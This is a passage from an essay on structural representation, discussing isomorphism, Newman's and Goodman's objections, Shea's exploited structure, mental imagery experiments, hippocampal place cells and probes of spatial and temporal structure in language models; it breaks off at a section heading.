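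If *R* is alphabetical order, the code words fail because of how the workshop assigns them to the rods. "Plum" comes after "ash", but the plum rod is shorter than the ash rod. Three words in alphabetical order have the same pattern as three rods in order of length, since both are rows of three. The words would therefore match the rods if "ash" stood for the shortest rod, "fig" for the middle one and "plum" for the longest.

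But *R* doesn't have to be a familiar relation like alphabetical order. We could define it to hold only for the ordered pairs ("fig", "ash"), ("fig", "plum") and ("ash", "plum"). This relation matches "longer than" perfectly, so under the definition as written, the code words preserve the order of the rods just as well as the voltages do. This is clearly a cheat, because we can only come up with the relation by reading the lengths off the lookup table.

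Unless we cheat, the code words preserve little beyond sameness and difference. Artiga calls such codes "nominal", a term he takes from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, and gives the example of numbers on football shirts. If the player who scored and the player who committed a foul wore the same number, they were the same player. But we learn nothing about two players by adding their numbers.

### Gramophone records and the shapes of states

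Ludwig Wittgenstein built his picture theory of language on this kind of match in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). In a notebook from 1914, he mentions a court in Paris that used dolls to represent a car accident. The dolls stand for people, and their arrangement shows how the people were arranged. He thought sentences work the same way. Names stand for objects, and the fact that the names are related in a certain way represents the objects as being related in a certain way too.

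Wittgenstein illustrates this with a gramophone record. The groove, the written notes and the sound waves look nothing like one another, but one general rule takes a musician from the score to the symphony, and another takes you from the groove to the symphony and so back to the score. Wittgenstein says that their inner similarity consists in there being such rules. This standard is easy to meet, because the workshop's lookup table is also a rule, which takes you from "plum" to a one-metre rod. The rule for reading a score is more impressive because it covers symphonies that nobody has written yet, whereas the table covers only three rods. Wittgenstein also said very little about what attaches a name to its object.

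The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman applied the idea to minds in 1970. They asked people to rank the 105 possible pairs of fifteen US states by how similar the two states are in shape, once from memory, given only the names, and once while looking at the outlines. The two rankings were very similar, and visible features of the outlines, such as how straight the borders are, helped to explain both.

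Shepard and Chipman called the match between remembered and real shapes a second-order isomorphism. They thought your idea of a square needn't be square, but should be more closely related to your idea of a rectangle than to your idea of "a green flash or the taste of persimmon". The experiment supports this fairly well, but it compares people's judgements with other judgements by the same people, so it is weaker evidence about what the ideas themselves are like. Someone who had memorised a description of each state, such as "nearly rectangular, with one wavy side", could produce much the same ranking by counting the features that two descriptions share.

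The philosopher Cummins changed his mind about resemblance. In a 1989 book he argued that symbols don't resemble the things they stand for, and asked what could resemble a number. On the structural view, any series can if it has a first member and exactly one next member after each. The book also contains a good example of useful structure. "XXII times LXIV" means the same as "22 times 64", but the multiplication method children learn at school works only for the second, because moving a digit one column to the left multiplies its value by ten.

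By 1996 Cummins was defending isomorphism as the basis of representation, using the example of a driverless toy car. As the car moves, its wheels pull a card through it, and a pin running along a slit in the card steers the front wheels. Where the slit bends right, the car turns right. If the slit has the same bends as the track, the car reaches the end of the track without touching the sides, although nothing in the car detects them.

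In 1991 Chris Swoyer had called the purpose of such devices surrogative reasoning, which means working on a representation to reach conclusions about what it represents. Laying two threads end to end to learn about rods is a simple case, and Galileo's proof about falling bodies is a more sophisticated one. In 2004 Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie used the idea in a theory of mental content, arguing that relations among brain states could mirror relations among colours and shapes, even if no brain state is red or round. Such views have become popular. In 2018 the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, quoted by Artiga, wrote of "an emerging consensus" that representation in cognitive science is structural.

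### Whether it answers Berkeley

A structural match seems to avoid Berkeley's likeness principle, that an idea can be like nothing but another idea. His best arguments for the principle concern sensible properties. But a record's groove can have the same pattern as a symphony even though the groove is silent when nobody is playing the record. The definition requires only that *R* and *S* hold in the corresponding places, not that the two relations be alike. So ideas could match bodies in this way without sharing any sensible property with them.

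Berkeley could ask what *S* is. We got our notion of "longer than" from things we have seen and felt, so perhaps we aren't justified in applying it to bodies apart from our ideas. A defender of matter might then say that *S* is whatever relation among bodies has the same pattern as the relation among our ideas. Bertrand Russell held something like this in the 1920s. He thought that we can learn about the structure of the physical world from perception, but not about the qualities of the things in it. Max Newman, a mathematician, replied in 1928 that we learn almost nothing from a claim of this sort.

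### Newman's objection

Newman relied on a theorem that *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes from his article. According to the theorem, the members of any collection stand in relations with whatever structure you like, provided that the collection has the right number of members.

Suppose Ann is the mother of Bob and Cal, and Bob is the father of Dee. Suppose also that a teapot, a shoe, a coin and a key are on a table. Let *f* assign Ann to the teapot, Bob to the shoe, Cal to the coin and Dee to the key. Define *R* as the relation that holds between two of the objects exactly when *f* assigns a parent to the first and that parent's child to the second.

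| Pair of objects for which *R* holds | Parent and child |
|---|---|
| teapot, shoe | Ann, Bob |
| teapot, coin | Ann, Cal |
| shoe, key | Bob, Dee |

Of the sixteen ordered pairs of objects, *R* holds for these three and fails for the other thirteen. *S*, "is a parent of", holds for the three corresponding pairs of people and fails for the rest. So *R* holds exactly when *S* does, and the objects on the table have the same structure as the family.

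The proof works for any family of four. Each of the sixteen pairs can be in a relation or out of it, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible relations on four people, and the same method matches every one of them. The proof also works for any choice of *f*, since each of the 24 ways to pair four objects with four people gives a suitable *R*. The method fails only if the number of objects differs from the number of people. Three objects, for example, can't be paired one to one with four people.

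So to say that some relation or other among bodies has a certain structure is only to say that there are enough bodies. This is just as bad for a theory of representation, because if shared structure were enough, the things on the table would represent both Ann's family and every other collection of four things in the universe.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two ways of understanding what Russell claimed to know. If he claimed only that there are relations with a given structure, his knowledge does reduce to how many objects there are. But if he claimed to know the structure of the relations that actually hold between objects, he knew a great deal, even without knowing which relations they were. In the workshop, "higher voltages go with longer rods" is a substantial claim because we know what "higher" and "longer" mean before we compare the voltages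 with the lengths, and a faulty meter would make the claim false. The artificial relation among the code words was bound to match the rods' lengths because we constructed it that way.

The obvious remedy, ruling out artificial relations, requires saying which relations are real and why those are the ones that count, as in the dispute about cats and cherries. Newman expected his opponents to try this and thought they would have to divide relations into important and trivial ones, which he considered hard to justify. Allowing only natural relations is also too strict. The words "one", "two" and "three" have no natural order as sounds, but a child who has learned to recite them can use their order to count.

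### Goodman's objection

Nelson Goodman objected that resemblance is symmetric, while representation isn't. Isomorphism is symmetric too, because if a mapping *f* from vehicles to things preserves structure, so does its inverse. So if the voltages represented the rods because of their structure alone, the rods would also represent the voltages. Everything is also isomorphic to itself, since mapping each element to itself preserves structure, but hardly anything represents itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* lists the symmetry of resemblance among the arguments that convinced philosophers that images alone couldn't account for the mind.

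A homomorphism can run in one direction only, but that direction can be from the thing represented to its representation. Suppose a school sorts ninety pupils into three height bands and marks each band with a coloured badge. The badges represent the pupils' heights, but the rule that preserves structure goes from the pupils to the badges, because every pupil has one colour and each colour goes with many pupils. If the direction of the rule determined which set represents which, the pupils would represent the badges.

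I think Newman's and Goodman's objections refute the claim that shared structure is sufficient for representation. Williams reports that defenders of structural accounts rarely make that claim. They nearly always add that something must use the structure.

### Structure that something uses

Nicholas Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism can help to determine content only if a system uses it, and that a system can use only some isomorphisms. This gives two conditions for what philosophers call exploited structure:

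1. The system's processing is sensitive to the relation *R* among the vehicles, so that a difference in *R* makes a difference to what the system does next.
2. The system's success at some task depends on the match between *R* and *S*.

Shea points out that the processing in a rat's brain isn't sensitive to the colour of the cells. Suppose a set of neurons in the rat differed slightly in hue, and their order from red to violet happened to match the order of some places from north to south. The match would be perfect and would involve familiar relations on both sides, but the rat couldn't use it. If the neurons' firing rates had the same order, other neurons could respond to them.

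Shea makes a similar point about the British survey of India. By Newman's theorem, the pebbles on a London parade ground already matched the towns and rivers of India under some assignment. The survey was still worth doing because its map matched distances in India with distances on paper, which people can see and measure, and because distances in India mattered to the people trying to govern it. Shea therefore restricts *R* to relations that the system responds to and *S* to relations that matter for its tasks, so he doesn't need a general theory of which relations are natural.

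Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that a structural match can be a cause of success. Artiga takes a test from their work and Shea's. If improving the match makes the system more likely to succeed, and worsening it makes the system more likely to fail, that is some evidence that the system uses the match. If a fault gives the workshop's longest rod 0.3 volts instead of 0.9, the circuit that finds the highest voltage wrongly picks the middle rod. By contrast, replacing "fig" with "yew" in both the records and the lookup table changes the alphabetical order but causes no errors.

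But the voltages could also be used like code words. Someone who looks up each voltage in a table doesn't rely on the order of the voltages, and a scrambled set would do just as well with a new table. Artiga makes the same point about a cell in the eye that fires faster in brighter light. We can explain how it works with a list that gives each level of light, the firing rate it produces and the effect of that rate. If we scrambled the rates and adjusted their effects to match, the eye would work just as well. Whether a system exploits a structure therefore depends on how it uses the vehicles, which we can't find out by examining the vehicles alone.

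In an intermediate case, the structure helps even though nothing compares the vehicles. Shea (2023), in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, calls a set of representations organised when similar vehicles have similar contents. He counts honeybee dances as organised because similar dances indicate similar directions. A bee that misreads a dance slightly will still fly roughly the right way, whereas with a scrambled code a small misreading could send it in any direction. But each bee uses one dance at a time and doesn't need to compare dances, so Shea concludes that bees don't exploit a structural match between dances and directions.

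The two conditions also answer Goodman's objection. The toy car uses the card to get along the track, and nothing uses the track to get along the card, so the card represents the track and not the other way round. Shea notes that if the car kept detecting its position and used the card only to look up how to steer there, it would no longer exploit the match between distances along the card and distances along the track.

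### Whether resemblance still helps to fix content

Anyone who appeals to use concedes that resemblance can't fix content alone. It is less clear whether resemblance still helps fix content or only helps explain why a representation is useful.

Shea thinks structural resemblance is part of what fixes content. On a map with a few labels and some unlabelled dots, each unlabelled dot stands for a particular town because of its distance and direction from the other dots. Shea contrasts this with a list of names on which someone has decided that larger print will mean a taller person. The sizes match the heights, but the decision fixes what the sizes mean, and the match only makes the list accurate.

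The opposite answer is that resemblance helps people use a representation they already have. *Scientific representation* argues that similarity and isomorphism are common but not universal means of representation in scientific modelling, and that representation does not consist in either. An engineer can learn about a bridge from a scale model because the two are alike, but the model represents that bridge because of what the engineer uses it for. This answer also fits Field's account of the carpenter's thoughts, on which causes determine what the thoughts are about and any shared order is only a convenience.

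This answer has a clear advantage in explaining how a representation can be wrong. Suppose someone puts the card for one track into a car that is running on another. The card still matches the first track perfectly, so, as with the badly cut thread, the match alone can't explain the mistake. Cummins dealt with such cases by separating a representation's content from its target, the thing the system is applying it to. The card's content matches the first track but its target is the second, and the car crashes because the two tracks differ. *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006) similarly holds that homomorphism determines only what something could represent, and that causes or intentions determine what it actually represents.

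The two answers are partly about different things. A map represents particular towns and also the distances between them. In the workshop, a sensor connects each voltage with a particular rod, which requires no resemblance. But the match in order is plausibly part of the reason a higher voltage means a longer rod, because the circuit responds to the order of the voltages and succeeds only if the lengths have the same order. The match isn't enough to make the voltages represent length, though. If the rods are equally thick, the longer ones are also heavier, so the voltages match the order of the weights equally well. They represent length because the workshop uses the circuit to find a rod that will reach across a gap.

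Once the match across the whole set has given "higher" its meaning, a particular comparison can be false. If the meter is usually reliable but gives the longest rod 0.3 volts today, the voltages represent this rod as shorter than the middle one, which is false. A causal theorist can reply that "higher" means "longer" simply because greater length causes higher voltage, so the explanation doesn't need resemblance. That seems right for the workshop, where the match exists only because the sensor produces it. The unlabelled dot is a better case for Shea, since its position relative to other dots determines which town it stands for, although only because people use the map as a map.

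### Whether structural representations are just detectors

A detector, such as a smoke alarm or a cell that fires when something moves, is a state or mechanism that responds to a particular thing. Many philosophers consider detectors marginal representations at best. Some have hoped that exploited structure would separate real representations from detectors, but critics argue that it doesn't.

Artiga explains the dispute with a cell in a cricket's ear that fires when it picks up a bat's ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires fifty times faster when it is on than when it is off. Its two states match the presence and absence of ultrasound, and this match helps the cricket escape bats. In a weak sense, then, the cricket exploits a structural match. But if a drug made the cell fire a hundred times faster when on instead, the cricket would escape just as often, provided the cell still came on at the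 right times, so the cricket doesn't use the relation between the two states. Artiga thinks critics and defenders often talk past each other because they mean different things by "exploit", and he describes five possible meanings, each stricter than the one before.

| What exploiting the structure requires | Example that meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| The match explains how the system uses the individual vehicles successfully | The cricket's on–off cell |
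| The system relies on relations between vehicles as well | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| Some component also responds to those relations | Cells that fire together when they respond to parts of one object |
| The system also performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect that finds food by comparing its view with a remembered one |
| The system can also do all this without current input | A rat that plans a route |

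The bee's learned link shows why sensitivity and success are separate conditions. Artiga imagines a child who paints the flowers in a garden pink. Bees nearby learn to associate pink with nectar and go wrong when the paint comes off, while bees that live near sunflowers learn to associate yellow with nectar and keep finding it. The bees' success depends on whether the link in their brains matches a lasting link in the world, but they probably have no component that monitors how strong the link is. The cells in the next row do seem to meet Shea's first condition. In an experiment on a macaque, two cells fired in sync when a single bar crossed the areas they responded to, but not when two separate bars did. One hypothesis is that other neurons detect this timing and use it as a sign that the features belong to one object.

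Artiga has another objection to the stricter definitions. A cricket's cell relies on a structural match in the weak sense, yet it isn't a clear case of representation. So if a rat's plan for a route seems to be a clear case, perhaps that is because the rat can deal with places it isn't in, and the structural match adds nothing. He also doubts that the extra requirements pick out a natural kind, because a system can easily meet one without meeting another. For example, an animal's body clock is a simple detector of the time of day, but it can run for days without any light.

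Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) go further, arguing that structural representations face the same problems as detectors and are no better placed to solve them. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that some detectors meet even Gładziejewski's demanding definition of a structural representation. He compares detectors to the firing pin of a gun. The pin's position reliably indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include it for that reason, but it only passes on a cause and doesn't represent anything. Facchin concludes that structural representations don't function as representations either. Someone who thinks that detectors do represent could agree that some of them meet the definition and draw the opposite conclusion.

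These objections are mainly about what makes a state a representation at all. Artiga says he is not discussing what determines a representation's content. Even if he is right that planning makes the rat's states representations, their structure could still help determine which routes they represent.

The critics seem right that structural representations needn't contain any special kind of vehicle. In the workshop, each voltage comes from a detector, and the circuit that finds the highest voltage just compares detectors. But not every comparison of detectors gives a structural representation. Shea describes how the brain could work out an object's distance from signals about the directions in which the two eyes are pointing, since the eyes turn inwards more for nearer objects. The difference between the two signals then indicates the object's distance. Shea doesn't count this as structural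 representation, because the distance isn't a relation between the two directions that the signals represent. The workshop's circuit does qualify, because one voltage being higher than another represents a relation between the two rods those voltages represent.

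## What experiments on mental images and brain maps show

When asked whether a horse's tail hangs below its knees, many people say that they picture a horse and look. In the 1970s psychologists began to test whether there is anything picture-like in the head for them to look at. Neuroscientists have since found two very different kinds of map in the brain, only one of which is laid out rather like a picture. The other provides better evidence that a brain uses structural resemblance.

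### Scanning an imagined island

Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, asked eleven students to memorise a map of a fictional island with seven objects on it, including a hut, a well and a lake. The students drew the positions from memory until every object was within 0.64 cm of its correct place. On each trial, a student pictured the whole map, focused on one object and then heard a word. If the word named something on the map, the student imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. If it didn't, the student pressed a different button.

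The experimenters had placed the seven objects so that the 21 distances between one object and another all differed by at least half a centimetre. The average response time rose almost linearly with distance on the map. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

Someone who remembered the island as a list might also take longer to get from the hut to a distant lake, if more entries came between them. To rule this out, another experiment varied the distance between letters on a line separately from the number of letters in between. Distance made a difference even when no letters came between. In a control for the island experiment, eleven other students focused on an object in the same way but then only had to decide, as fast as they could, whether the second object was on the map. The correlation between distance and response time fell to 0.09. So distance mattered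 when people followed instructions to use the image, but not when they could answer in some other way.

The experimenters also asked people to imagine drawings of faces at different sizes and to shift their attention from the mouth to the eyes. The shift took longer for larger faces, as expected if people were scanning something like a picture. But the times didn't fit a definite scale. The experimenters tried to predict the times for full-size faces from those for half-size faces, assuming first that people had halved the length of the image and then that they had halved its area. Both predictions failed, and only the average of the two fitted acceptably.

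### Representing size without being large

In *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images*, Kosslyn says that an image is "neither large nor small" but represents size in the same way as the state you are in when you see something. He didn't claim that the image of a longer distance is itself longer, like the thread that stands for a longer rod, so he could have agreed with Putnam that it is absurd to ask whether your image of a three-foot table is three feet long.

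Kosslyn thought that images occur in what he later called a functional space, which he explained by describing how a computer stores a grid. Suppose a program stores a grid of three rows and three columns as nine numbers in a line, one row after another. The top right square is third in the line and the middle left square is fourth, so they are adjacent in memory but don't touch in the grid. The top left square does touch the middle left square, but they are three places apart in memory. Which squares count as neighbours depends on how the program gets from one to another, regardless of where the computer stores them.

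Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) built a computer model along these lines. An image in the model is a pattern of filled squares in a grid. The program scans the image by shifting the pattern in small steps until the target part is at the centre, so longer distances take more steps. The pattern preserves the spatial relations in the scene but not its size, so it resembles the scene structurally.

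Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, objects that a program can read the last square on a path through a stored grid immediately after the first, because nothing about the grid forces it to visit the squares in between. In real space, a moving speck must take longer to go further, because time is distance divided by speed. A programmer can add a rule that the program must pass through every square on the way, but then the rule, rather than the grid, explains the response times. Pylyshyn concludes that a functional space explains the results only if it stands in for a real one, meaning a picture physically spread out in the brain.

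The 1979 paper does give a reason for shifting an image in small steps. A system that doesn't know exactly how far to shift the image can check after each step whether it has gone far enough, and it can easily correct the small distortions each step introduces. But Kosslyn and colleagues also allowed for a "blink", in which a person drops the image and creates a new one in the right position, which should take the same time whatever the distance. They had some evidence for this, since scanning was faster over short distances and blinking was faster over long ones. Pylyshyn replied that a model with both options can fit almost any result. That seems a fair criticism of the island experiment, because if people can blink, the grid alone doesn't explain why they scanned.

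### What people know about looking

Pylyshyn thinks that people asked to imagine scanning a map do their best to reproduce what scanning a real map would be like. They know, perhaps without being able to put it into words, that looking from one place to another takes longer if the places are further apart, so they wait longer before pressing the button. He calls this knowledge tacit. It needn't involve guessing what the experimenter hopes to find, or knowing anything about how the brain works.

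He compares the subjects with a sealed box that emits long and short pulses. Pairs of short pulses usually come before single short ones, except after one particular combination. You could study the wiring without finding out why, because the pulses are Morse code for English words and the pattern is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". The pattern comes from what the pulses represent, and the same box would produce a different pattern if it were sending French. The scanning times might similarly reflect what people believe about maps rather than how their brains store images.

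If so, changing the task should change the result. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a map on which each light went off as the next came on. The subjects then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place on a memorised map, then gave its compass direction from a second place. They had to consult the image and attend to the second place, but distance again made no difference.

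The psychologists Charles Richman, David Mitchell and Steven Reznick showed that beliefs can affect scanning times. They used a map with two roads of equal length, one with an 80-mile sign and the other with a 20-mile sign, and people took longer to scan the "80-mile" road. Kosslyn and colleagues replied that although beliefs can affect scanning times, this doesn't show that they did in the island experiment. They also pointed to an experiment in which people judged whether three landmarks on an imagined map lay in a straight line. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart, even though nobody had asked them to scan anything.

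Later work didn't settle the matter. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that how fast people scan mental images is highly correlated with how fast they scan things they can see. This could be because the two processes share a mechanism or because people are good at imitating how they scan visible things. Pylyshyn accepts that tacit knowledge doesn't explain everything. In mental rotation experiments, people take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same solid shape the further one shape is turned from the other. Pylyshyn thinks this probably reflects limits on how much the mind can compute at once. The scanning experiments are good evidence that people can use metric information about a map, but a list of coordinates would contain that information too.

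### Imagery without arrays

In a commentary on the 1979 paper, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that a mental image is a description made of nodes and labelled links, with no need for a grid. Each node stands for an object or one of its parts, and each link gives the position and orientation of one part relative to another in three dimensions. On this account, you form an image by adding information about how each part is related to your imagined point of view. You can then work out relations you never explicitly stored, such as whether a horse's knees are higher than the tip of its tail, without filling in a picture.

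Hinton used this to explain why people "zoom in" on small details. Suppose two parts of an imagined object have positions 10 and 11, and each value may be wrong by up to half a unit. The distance between them could then be anything from 0 to 2. If you imagine the object ten times larger, the positions are 100 and 110, and with the same errors the distance is between 9 and 11. So enlarging the image gives a more accurate answer even though nothing in the head gets bigger.

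He also asked readers to imagine two equilateral triangles of the same size, one upright and the other upside down with its tip on the middle of the upright one's base, and to count the parallelograms. People often find the diamond in the centre but miss two larger ones that are much easier to see in a drawing. If you had a picture in your head, you should be able to divide it up in a new way, whereas if you had a description of two triangles, you would have to work out the parallelograms. Pylyshyn reports similar results from Peter Slezak, whose subjects memorised shapes that look like something else when turned by 90 degrees. None of them could recognise the new shape by rotating the original in imagination, although they could draw the original from memory and see the answer when they turned the drawing.

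These are good reasons to doubt that people inspect an inner picture as they would a real one, but they don't count against structural resemblance in general. Although Hinton rejects the array, the positions in his descriptions are continuous quantities that change steadily as an imagined object moves further to the right. Like the workshop's voltages, such values can preserve an order without being laid out in space.

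### A picture on the surface of the brain

In a 1978 footnote, Kosslyn allowed that there could literally be a screen in the head, if images turned out to be projected onto the surface of the brain. The obvious place to look is the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. In 1982 Roger Tootell and colleagues injected monkeys with a radioactive sugar that active cells absorb, then showed them a flickering pattern of rings and spokes. When they flattened the cortex and made an image of the radioactivity, they could see the rings and spokes in it.

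This map is the closest thing to a picture in the head that anyone has found. Spatial relations on the cortex stand for spatial relations in the visual field, although the copy is badly distorted. The central ten degrees of vision take up roughly half of the map. Each side of the brain covers the opposite half of the visual field, so two neighbouring points on either side of the midline are mapped in different hemispheres. The map is of the visual field, not the room, so a small table nearby and a large one further away can activate patches of the same length.

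Kosslyn and his colleagues then looked for such patterns when people only imagine things. In a 1995 brain-scanning study, people closed their eyes and imagined objects at different sizes. Larger images produced activity further forward in the visual cortex, where cells respond to points further from the centre of vision. In 1999 the group reported that magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex slowed people's judgements about imagined stripes as well as visible ones. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) argue that tacit knowledge explains imagery only partly at best, and that knowledge about the brain is crucial for settling the debate.

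In 2003, Pylyshyn denied that activity in the cortex maps the size of imagined objects. He also thought that such a map wouldn't prove that people reason by inspecting it. The magnetic stimulation is better evidence on this second point than the scans because it suggests that the activity contributes to the task, though it doesn't show that the activity's spatial arrangement contributes.

More recent evidence is mixed. In 2021, Alfredo Spagna and colleagues combined the results of 46 brain-scanning studies, 27 of them specifically about visual imagery. They found no evidence of imagery-related activity in early visual cortex, but they did find it in a region of the left temporal lobe, further along the visual system. They also noted that patients whose damage is confined to the back of the brain typically still have vivid mental images. But in 2022, Serra Favila and colleagues found that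 remembering a pattern produces activity at roughly the right place in the visual map, though the activity is more diffuse than when seeing the pattern.

In 2025 Shuai Chang and colleagues studied people with aphantasia, who report having no visual images. The researchers could use activity in the primary visual cortex to identify what these people were trying to imagine, about as accurately as they could for other people. But the patterns of activity were unlike those produced by seeing. In people with ordinary imagery, the two kinds of pattern were similar enough for a program trained on one to recognise the other. So the visual cortex can contain information about what someone is trying to imagine even if they experience no image.

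According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most experts probably still accept some form of picture theory. The evidence supports a fairly weak form, in which imagining something often partly reactivates the maps used for seeing. Pylyshyn himself admitted he didn't really believe imagery is just like other reasoning. He thought nobody had yet said how it differs.

Even in ordinary vision, it isn't clear that the brain uses the layout of the visual map. Suppose a surgeon could shuffle the cells of the visual cortex, stretching their connections so that every cell still exchanged the same signals with the same partners at the same times. The layout would be lost, but you would see exactly as before, because the rest of the brain responds to which cells are connected and when they fire. Those connections may well have a structure that matches the visual field, but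 that structure would survive the shuffling. The map may exist because keeping cells that work together close together requires less wiring.

### Maps that don't look like maps

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory, contains cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered these place cells in rats in 1971. One cell might fire in the north corner of a box and another by the food. The cells' arrangement doesn't follow the terrain, so neighboring cells can respond to opposite ends of a room. When a rat moves to a different room, the same cells often fire in a new and apparently unrelated set of places. Considered individually, place cells are rather like the workshop's code words.

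The cells match the terrain in how they fire together. As a rat runs down a corridor, cells for nearby places fire at nearly the same time, which strengthens the connections between them. Cells for distant places rarely fire together. In the definition of structural resemblance, *R* is then "tends to fire together with" and *S* is "is near". Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found in 1994 that cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept afterwards. So the relation lasts when the rat isn't moving through the places, and the brain could use it to work out routes.

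Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster looked for evidence of this in 2013. They recorded up to 250 hippocampal cells at once in each of four rats as the rats searched for food in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. One well was "home" for the day, and the rat had to return there after finding food in a well chosen at random. Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena from where it was standing. When the rat was about to go home, the sequences tended to lead towards the home well, and they predicted the route it then took. They did so even when the rat had never before gone home from that starting point, so the sequences can't simply have been replays of earlier trips.

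These recordings don't show that the sequences guide the rats, because the cells might reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues tested whether place cells can affect behaviour. Mice ran along a virtual corridor and learned to lick for a reward in one part of it. The researchers identified cells that fired near the reward and used light to activate a small number of them while the mice were somewhere else. The mice licked more, as if they had reached the reward.

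This is strong evidence that place cells affect what an animal does, but it isn't yet evidence that the animal uses relations among the cells, which exploited structure requires. If each cell were an independent detector whose firing meant "reward here", switching on the right cells would have the same effect.

A 2023 experiment by Can Liu and colleagues comes closer. They used light to disturb the order in which rats' place cells fired along particular routes, while leaving the network's overall activity largely intact. Afterwards, the rats' brains no longer replayed those routes, and the rats were worse at learning efficient new ones. Yet groups of cells that had fired together still reactivated together, and the rats could still learn which setting went with a reward. So the order of firing seems to matter for learning routes but not for linking a setting with a reward. The experiment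 interfered with both the formation of the sequences and their later use, so it doesn't prove that the rats read routes off a stored map. But the results are hard to explain if each cell works only as a separate label for a place.

The structure may also extend to places an animal has never been. Abraham Vollan and colleagues reported in 2025 that, as rats move, the position represented by activity in the hippocampus and a neighbouring region sweeps outwards from the rat's current position several times a second, alternately to the left and the right. Some sweeps reached places that the rats had never visited or couldn't get to. A detector that fires only when the animal is in a certain place couldn't do that. Researchers have yet to show what the rats gain from these sweeps.

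Place cells are probably the best evidence so far that a brain uses structural resemblance, and they look nothing like a picture. But resemblance alone doesn't determine which place a pattern of firing represents, because the same pattern matches two corridors of the same shape equally well. The pattern is presumably connected with one corridor and not the other because the rat learned it there, which is the kind of causal link that Field relied on.

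The case of place cells also doesn't generalise to everything a brain represents. Finding a new route requires information about how places are related, so a system that preserves those relations has an obvious advantage. A rat that has learned to freeze when it hears a certain tone doesn't need to compare the tone with anything. A single state that the tone reliably causes, and that makes the rat freeze, would be enough, even if it belonged to no structured set. The experiments on place cells give no reason to deny that such a state is a representation, though one could deny it on other grounds.

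## Structure found inside trained neural networks

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the cells in a rat's brain, and they can control even fewer. Researchers studying artificial neural networks can record every unit and set any of them to any value. This makes it much easier to find out whether a network's internal structure resembles that of something else, and whether the network's processing depends on that resemblance.

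### Activation space, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

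If a layer had two units, you could plot its activity as a point on graph paper, with one unit's activity along the bottom and the other's up the side. A layer with *n* units needs a space with *n* dimensions, called its activation space. In large language models, *n* is often several thousand. The distance and direction from one point to another in this space are the obvious candidates for *R* in the definition of structural resemblance.

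A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal activity. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each unit's activity by a fixed number and adds up the results. Researchers might train one to predict the latitudes of some cities and then test it on others. They usually score it by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

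A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from a network, but not that the network uses it. If the hues of a rat's neurons happened to match the order of some places, a probe could read that order from the hues, even though the rat's brain doesn't respond to hue. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and observe the effect.

In an intervention, researchers either remove some of the network's internal activity (ablation) or replace it with activity from a different input, then check whether the output changes. Of the two methods, only interventions test whether the network uses that activity. Even an intervention may not be enough to show that structure is exploited, as in the experiment where researchers switched on place cells in mice.

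### Colours, places and dates

Shepard and Chipman had compared two rankings of pairs of US states. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, made a similar comparison using 18 common colour terms and three language models trained only on text. They ranked pairs of terms by how similar the models' activity was for the two terms, and again by how similar the colours look to people.

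The rankings agreed only slightly better than chance. With the terms in ordinary sentences, the best layer of the model BERT had a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings. This means that for any two pairs of colours, both rankings put the same pair as more alike about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Violet was near purple and far from olive in both, but the match didn't seem to extend to the finer order within groups of similar colours. Simple counts of the words that occur within three words of each colour term reached 0.17, so at least part of the match doesn't require a large network.

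In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for maps and timelines inside Llama-2 and Pythia models that had already been trained on general text. They gave the models names such as "Caspian Sea" and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the resulting activity. They trained only the probes, though Williams describes them as training language models on a tailored dataset. For the largest Llama-2 model, *R*² on places the probe hadn't trained on was 0.911 for the whole world but only 0.359 for places within New York City. For the release dates of songs, films and books, it was 0.885.

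Gurnee and Tegmark saw that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model had one arbitrary state for each country, a probe that had learned where each country is could still put every city in the middle of its country and score quite well. So they trained probes with a whole country missing and tested them on that country. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features and that the probes had memorised how to convert them into coordinates.

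In the smallest Llama-2 model, they also intervened on a unit that was correlated with release dates. They gave the model sentences saying that a song, film or book was written in "19", held the unit at various values, and found that this could change which decade the model predicted. This is good evidence that the unit affects predictions about dates, but it doesn't show that the model uses distances on a timeline, let alone a map.

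### What word counts produce by themselves

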